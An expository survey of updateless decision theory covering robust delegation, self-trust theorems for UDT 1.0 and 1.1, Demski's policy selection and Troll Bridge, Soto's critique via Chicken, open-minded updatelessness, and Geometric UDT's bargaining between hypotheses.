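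An empirically updateless agent therefore hands control to a simple policy that it understands, while a logically updateless agent hands control to a stronger agent that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant uses the term *robust delegation* for the general problem of how a limited agent can get a more powerful one to do what the limited agent wants. The limited agent is in control at first, because it designs the other, but may find it hard to stay in control. In most applications the limited agent is a person and the powerful one is an AI system. Robust delegation includes value learning (getting the system to learn what people want) and corrigibility (getting it to let people correct it).

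Demski and Garrabrant later wrote that the first agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides what to build, but that the successor has all the power in another, because it is much more intelligent. Even a successor that tries to respect the first agent's goals has to interpret them, and the first agent may be easy to manipulate and may use the wrong concepts to describe the world.

Reflective stability makes the problem harder because the agent's earlier and later selves must never want different things. Garrabrant thinks this requires a single centre of control throughout. That centre must be simple enough for the weak early agent to follow, and the powerful later agent must keep working for it.

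A reader asked whether it matters if the limited agent understands how its successor becomes powerful. The agent might be able to check some relevant facts about the process without knowing exactly what the process would produce. Garrabrant replied that some approaches need this partial understanding, while others treat the stronger agent as a black box.

People building an AI are in a similar position to an agent choosing its successor, but they have an extra difficulty because they have no explicit utility function to copy into the AI. An agent with such a function can at least copy it, even if the successor then has trouble interpreting it.

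### When an agent has no reason to interfere

Demski and colleagues study when an agent would leave its later self unmodified. They say that one agent *trusts* another if the first, given the opportunity, wouldn't prefer to modify the second. The definition also covers a person deciding whether to trust an AI system, and a system that has to let people make their own decisions. The results are mathematical sketches.

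The first formalizes the argument that UDT 1.1 has no reason to rewrite itself. In the model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in certain ways to certain observations. Each such action is paired with another that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot could use a soldering iron on its own circuits or only pretend to.

Given a policy π, we can replace each self-modifying action with its twin and write the forced responses directly into the policy. We repeat this until no self-modification is left. The result is the *effective policy*, eff(π). *Policy fairness* is the assumption that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility:

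If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(*U* | π₁) = E(*U* | π₂).

The theorem is that, under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. For any such policy π, eff(π) contains no self-modification, so applying the procedure to it again changes nothing. This means π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, so by policy fairness they are equally good. For example, an agent that could install a rule at noon making it pay Omega at 1 pm would do just as well by pretending to install the rule and then paying.

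The words "strictly prefer" matter because the agent might still rewrite itself when doing so makes no difference. Policy fairness also excludes some ordinary reasons for rewriting a program, such as saving electricity, since two programs that behave alike could then have different payoffs.

Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because it leaves no separate later decision for the agent to trust. They prefer results that satisfy the *Vingean principle*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed in 2013. Under this principle, an agent may be unable to predict what its successor will do, and has to trust it from more general reasoning. The UDT 1.1 theorem covers only what Garrabrant would call the easy case.

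UDT 1.0 is closer to the hard case because it chooses each response without knowing exactly what its others will be. Since it can fail to coordinate with itself, the first theorem about it assumes *policy coordination* as well as policy fairness. Policy coordination means that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. This rules out the case with the red and green buttons, where green can look worse on each try even though two greens are best. Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But the proof depends mainly on the agent believing its own decisions are good, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

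They then prove the same conclusion from five narrower assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification*: a self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness*: forcing a response is worth the same as performing the outward twin of the self-modifying action when that response is already in place.
- *Knowledge of decision procedure*: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which action this will produce.
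- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the later action it will rate highest on its own is also the one that belongs to the best combination of an earlier and a later action.
- *Faith in joint argmax*: the agent expects to do at least as well by relying on its later calculation of that best combination as by naming the best combination now.

Suppose that at noon the agent considers forcing a particular response at 1 pm. By fine-grained fairness, this is worth the same as performing the twin action with the response already fixed. That can't be better than the best combination of actions at noon and 1 pm. By faith in joint argmax, the agent can do at least as well by leaving the 1 pm action to its later calculation. By action coordination, UDT 1.0 would choose the action which that calculation selects, and the agent already knows that it follows UDT 1.0. So some noon action without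 self-modification is at least as good as forcing the response.

This result satisfies the Vingean principle, since the agent can trust its later decision without knowing what it will be. But Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on self-modification are severe. They think it should be possible to relax them, but expect some to remain, especially for agents that learn from experience. If a modification is permanent, the agent will never have seen all the consequences.

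They also note that the proof requires the agent to reason about its own expectations, and that the framework they cite for doing this without contradiction is not computationally feasible. They consider faith in joint argmax a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and say that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

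These theorems describe an agent trusting itself at another time. The agent uses the same prior for its earlier and later decisions, and the model doesn't represent any growth in its computing power, so the theorems don't yet cover Garrabrant's problem of a weak agent trusting a stronger one.

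## How long to think before committing

An agent that chooses its successor also has to decide when to choose. Wei Dai raised this difficulty in a comment on Garrabrant's argument about Son of X. If an agent commits after very little thought, its probabilities for mathematical statements may be so poor that it picks a terrible policy. If it thinks longer, it may work out the facts it needed to ignore and then refuse to pay Omega.

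Dai added that rival AI developers could end up in a harmful race. If an agent commits before working out what the others have committed to, they have to treat its commitment as fixed and adapt to it. Each developer therefore has a reason to give its agent less time to think than would otherwise be best. Dai wanted to avoid this but didn't know how.

A respondent, apparently Garrabrant, proposed leaving the stopping point, the stage at which the agent consults its logical inductor, as an adjustable number. One could then try to prove that an agent with a high enough number does well on problems far enough along in a sequence. The respondent admitted that this wouldn't solve Dai's problem, but said it might show what a solution would achieve.

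### Policy selection

Abram Demski developed a version of this plan in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which had appeared by February 2018. The agent faces a sequence of decision problems. On the *n*th problem, it takes four steps:

1. It runs a logical inductor for *f*(*n*) steps, where *f*(*n*) is much smaller than *n*.
2. It uses these early prices to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list, and picks the best. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and outputs an action.
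3. It continues running the inductor to step *n*.
4. It gives the later prices to the chosen policy and takes the resulting action.

Now and then the agent picks a policy at random instead, to learn about policies it would otherwise avoid. The list has to grow slowly as *n* increases. Otherwise, most of the estimates could be bad, and the policy that looked best might be the one the agent had overestimated most.

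Suppose *n* is 1,000,000 and *f*(*n*) is its square root, 1,000. If Omega's game depends on a digit of pi that the inductor needs 20,000 steps to settle, the early prices still give each parity a probability of about one half. The agent picks a policy of paying, and it still pays if later prices show that the digit is even. If the inductor needs only 300 steps, the agent already knows the digit when it picks its policy, so it refuses to pay if the digit is even. A slower-growing *f* would make it pay on easier digits too. But if *f*(*n*) were the number of digits in *n*, the agent would choose its policy after seven steps, when the prices could be almost anything.

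The method also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, if the predictor has enough computing power to follow the agent's choice of policy. The agent then takes one box, and the predictor fills it. In the blackmail case with the scandal, the agent learns to refuse, because a policy of paying doesn't make the scandal less likely.

In another of Demski's problems, somebody builds an agent to plant flowers, and switches it on only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant them, but it would prefer planting them to never existing. It plants the flowers if it chooses its policy before working out that it exists. But if its inductor starts with axioms about the agent, or with data from the agent's senses, the agent may know from the beginning that it exists, and then no *f* would make it choose its policy early enough.

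Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing *f*. The agent must choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns whatever it should ignore. Demski doubted that there was a principled way to find this point, but expected that something formal could be said about it.

Policy selection is close to Son of X, since an early agent picks a program for a later one to run. If the early agent could pick any program, giving that program the later prices would hardly matter, because the program could run its own inductor. Demski sees a difference in practice, because the useful policies tend to be short rules that rely on the inductor for most of the computation. One such rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility according to the later prices.

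One commenter asked why the agent shouldn't add another level, using even earlier prices to decide how to choose a policy from the early prices. Another later answered that extra levels give the agent more chances to avoid harmful information, but leave the first decision to an even more ignorant agent. Adding levels also leaves open how fast *f* should grow.

### Troll Bridge

Policy selection fails on a problem called Troll Bridge no matter how carefully we choose *f*. The agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as one of its random trials. An agent that starts out wary of the bridge crosses only in these trials, so it sees an explosion every time and never learns that the bridge is usually safe.

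An agent that starts out confident fails too, according to a proof sketch that Demski credits mainly to a colleague. Let *C* be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent has a proof of *C* when it chooses its policy, and that it crosses anyway.
2. It can't have crossed because crossing looked best, since an inductor that has run for long enough would take the proof into account. So it must have crossed as a trial, and the troll blows up the bridge.
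3. Therefore, if *C* is provable, *C* is true. The agent can work this out for itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if *C* is provable, then *C* is true" can also prove *C*. So the agent proves *C*, and from then on it crosses only in trials.

A slower-growing *f* only postpones this, because the agent eventually finds the proof as long as *f* keeps growing. Demski hadn't checked the sketch in detail. A commenter doubted it and suggested testing it on an inductor in which a trader with 90% of the money is determined to cross. Demski expected that trader to go bankrupt as soon as the theorem prover proved that crossing was bad, but agreed that somebody should check.

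### Where to draw the line

Choosing *f* well requires knowing roughly how hard the relevant facts are to compute. The commenter who had doubted that a weak agent could know this believed that the rest was easy if an inductor could guess it, and that the agent should then spend a small, fixed time choosing a successor and run it. The reply was that an inductor's beliefs after such a short time could be bad enough to produce a terrible successor.

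In the comments under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski asks what the agent should do if Omega's game depends on whether a large number is prime. There are many quick checks that rule out some numbers, and it isn't clear how many of them the agent should use. Suppose that Omega asks for $10 if a certain 100-digit number isn't prime, and would have paid $1,000 if it were. The agent's answer can change several times as it thinks:

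| What the agent has worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Average result of paying |
|---|---|---|
| It has 100 digits | About 1 in 230 | Loses about $5.60 |
| It ends in 7 | About 1 in 92 | Gains about $1 |
| Its digits add up to a multiple of 3 | None | Loses $10 |

The agent should refuse if it stops after the first line, pay if it stops after the second, and refuse if it reaches the third, but the game doesn't specify where it should stop.

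One suggested rule gives the early agent thinking time proportional to the length of the question. With much less, it couldn't read the question. The agent then has time to add up the digits, so it refuses. If Omega instead asks about the trillionth digit of pi, the question is short and the calculation is long, so the agent pays. A weakness of the rule is that the asker can change how much the agent knows by rewording the question. Omega could write the position of the digit as a long string of "1 + 1 + 1", which would give the agent time to calculate the digit.

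It may be better to decide what an updateless agent should ignore by looking at the predictor, since the agent needs to ignore only what the predictor varies. The case against paying on digits of pi relied on Omega having to imagine false arithmetic, but a variant removes this requirement. Today, neither Omega nor the agent can calculate a certain digit, and Omega estimates the probability that the agent would pay $1 tomorrow if the digit turned out to be odd. Tomorrow both will know the digit. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with the probability it estimated today. If it is odd, the agent can choose whether to pay the $1.

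A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, and Omega never has to imagine that an odd digit is even. The agent can safely think about anything that doesn't reveal the digit, and should then choose its policy. But it can do this only because it knows what Omega is estimating and when.

### Whether the trade-off can be removed

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (February 2024) that no general rule can determine what an agent should update on. Learning a fact helps the agent when it needs the fact, but may hurt it when someone else is responding to how it would use the fact. The agent has to weigh these possibilities before it knows which situations it will face.

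Soto argues that if the agent learns everything first and then decides what to use, the problem only moves to that decision. If the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can still exploit that dependence. If it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, the agent made it in advance and is simply being updateless.

Soto's main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. A driver who plans to watch the other and swerve if necessary will avoid a crash, but an opponent who predicts this can go straight and win. So it helps to commit to going straight before learning anything about the other driver. Suppose that winning is worth 10, crashing −100 and swerving 0. A driver who is 95% sure that the other will swerve expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 from committing. If both drivers start with this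 belief, both commit and crash.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a properly updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it will respond to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that talk of agents being afraid to learn was a simplification. But the earlier self still has to decide how later actions should depend on what the agent learns, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Soto had seen no convincing argument that highly intelligent agents would start with priors that let them coordinate.

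Yudkowsky's point settles how an agent should treat information once it has a prior it trusts, but it doesn't help the drivers in the example, who are both doing what is best according to their priors.

Another commenter preferred an agent that updates on all computations but not on observations, so that it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. This agent would lose Omega's game with a digit of pi. The commenter doubted that such games would be common, and thought the agent could make a special commitment if one came up. Soto answered that bargaining can have the same structure, and that the agent would have to make any such commitment before thinking about it much.

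### Mugging with evidence

Demski and colleagues, by contrast, want an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that would be an advantage, because an agent that has barely started thinking has a terrible prior. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a biased coin. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips before the flip that counts. As before, Omega asks for $10 after heads and may pay $100 after tails.

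What the agent should do depends on how Omega works out what it would have done:

- If Omega keeps the practice flips as they were, the agent should use them. When the chance of heads is *h*, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *h*) × $100 − *h* × $10, which is positive when *h* is below 10/11.
- If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should always pay. The coin is fair on average, so this policy is worth $45.

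If every bias is equally likely at first, the chance of heads after *k* practice flips that all land heads is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). In the first version, paying gains $1 on average after eight heads, when the chance is 9/10, but loses about 83 cents after ten, when it is 11/12. In the second version, the agent should pay even after ten heads, because refusing would reduce its chance of getting the $100 whenever the coin lands tails.

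More generally, an agent can update on a piece of information as usual if how it responds to that information has almost no effect on how well it does in other possible cases, or on how likely each case is. An agent that applied this rule to the results of computations could correct most of its early mistakes and ignore a result only when it had a reason to.

An observation is harder to define when the agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's whole set of beliefs as the observation, so that a policy assigns an action to every set of beliefs the agent might come to hold. But an inductor assigns prices to only a limited number of statements at any time. A statement listing all those prices would be far longer than any of those statements, so the inductor would have no price for it.

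Sam Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian logical induction* adds rules for these very long statements. The inductor assigns a probability today to each price list it might have tomorrow, and today's price for any statement must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose that "the digit is even" costs 50 cents today and will cost either 80 or 30 cents tomorrow. The inductor must then give 80 cents a probability of 40%, since 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50. When tomorrow's prices arrive, the agent can treat the change as an ordinary Bayesian update on the new price list. This supplies the structure that a logical inductor's beliefs lacked in the hidden-bit problem.

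Eisenstat's rules still allow some useless answers. An inductor can satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, which means it assigns zero probability to any change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would help. One is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. Another, which Soto proposed, is that an agent confident that something holds for every number should also be confident that it holds for each particular number, however long the statement. They hope that some version of these conditions will let UDT 1.0 work with computations and lead to more realistic theorems about trust. They haven't shown that such an agent would update when it should.

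### Letting the prior change

An agent might also stay updateless but allow itself to revise its prior. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author introduced this idea as *open-minded updatelessness* in July 2023, for cases where the agent thinks of a possibility it had missed or changes its mind about how to choose a prior. Demski's definition in LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, is broader and covers any method that changes some probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

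Demski defended the idea in August 2024 with a case in which a bad prior does lasting damage. Suppose an agent on Earth starts with a 50% credence that it lives in a world of lizards, who richly reward any agent that would refuse to pay Omega on Earth. A UDT agent keeps refusing even after it is certain that it doesn't live among the lizards, because refusing is still the best policy according to its prior. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many different worlds, but a broad prior probably includes some possibilities like this. Dai replied that an ordinary Bayesian agent could also start with a strange belief, for example that a god will reward it after death for not eating apples. Demski thought the problem was worse for UDT and harder to fix.

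As a remedy, Demski considered having the agent use a prior that lags behind its current beliefs but keeps moving forward. At time *t*, the agent chooses its policy with the beliefs it had at an earlier time *f*(*t*). It would eventually stop refusing for the lizards' sake. But if Omega came back every week and asked for money because of the same coin toss, the agent would also eventually stop paying. An earlier version of the agent might want to prevent this. Somebody would also again have to choose how fast *f* should grow.

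*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* gives a partial answer for agents that people build, arguing that they should update at least until they are smarter and more knowledgeable than we are. This would prevent a developer's early guesses from binding the agent permanently, but the agent would give up whatever it could have gained by committing sooner.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski made a concrete proposal in *Geometric UDT* (6 November 2025). The motivating example is an AI that thinks there is a 50% chance that people value puppies and a 50% chance that they value rainbows, and will soon find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing.

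A UDT agent has no difficulty with this version. Making whatever people turn out to value is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth only 50. The difficulty arises if each set of values also covers what happens in the world where people have the other set. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbours". Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 if people value rainbows, or 100 on average, while making what people value in each world is still worth 95. So the UDT agent always makes rainbows, even after learning that people value puppies.

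Geometric UDT treats the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updateful agent would do. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over this fallback, which is the Nash bargaining solution. In the example, the fallback gives the puppy hypothesis 90, and always making rainbows would give it nothing, so that policy is ruled out. Neither side can gain here without the other losing, so the agent makes puppies in one world and rainbows in the other. In other problems, both sides could gain by trading across the two worlds.

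A commenter objected that always making rainbows was right if people would care equally about both worlds, since that policy has the highest expected value. Demski replied that people who aren't sure of their own values might prefer a policy they know to be better by their true values, whatever those are. In the example, such a policy protects people who value puppies from an agent that ignores them, but choosing it means giving up the policy that is best by the original prior.

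The proposal also has a technical weakness when two hypotheses are exactly opposed, so that any gain for one is a loss for the other. No fair bargain can then raise the product of the gains above zero, even if every other hypothesis could benefit. A broad prior might contain many such pairs, and Demski suggests that the agent may have to limit the bargaining to a winning coalition of hypotheses.

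Bargaining also gives different answers to counterfactual mugging depending on who the parties are. If they are "heads" and "tails", and the fallback is to refuse, heads has no reason to agree to pay, since tails has nothing to offer in return. Demski's earlier essay used a harsher fallback, in which both sides get nothing. If the agent has $50 and Omega will make its offer five times on the same coin toss, paying *k* times leaves the agent with $50 − $10*k* after heads and $50 + $100*k* after tails. The product of these amounts is highest when *k* is 2, so the agent pays twice and then refuses. Ordinary UDT would pay all five times.
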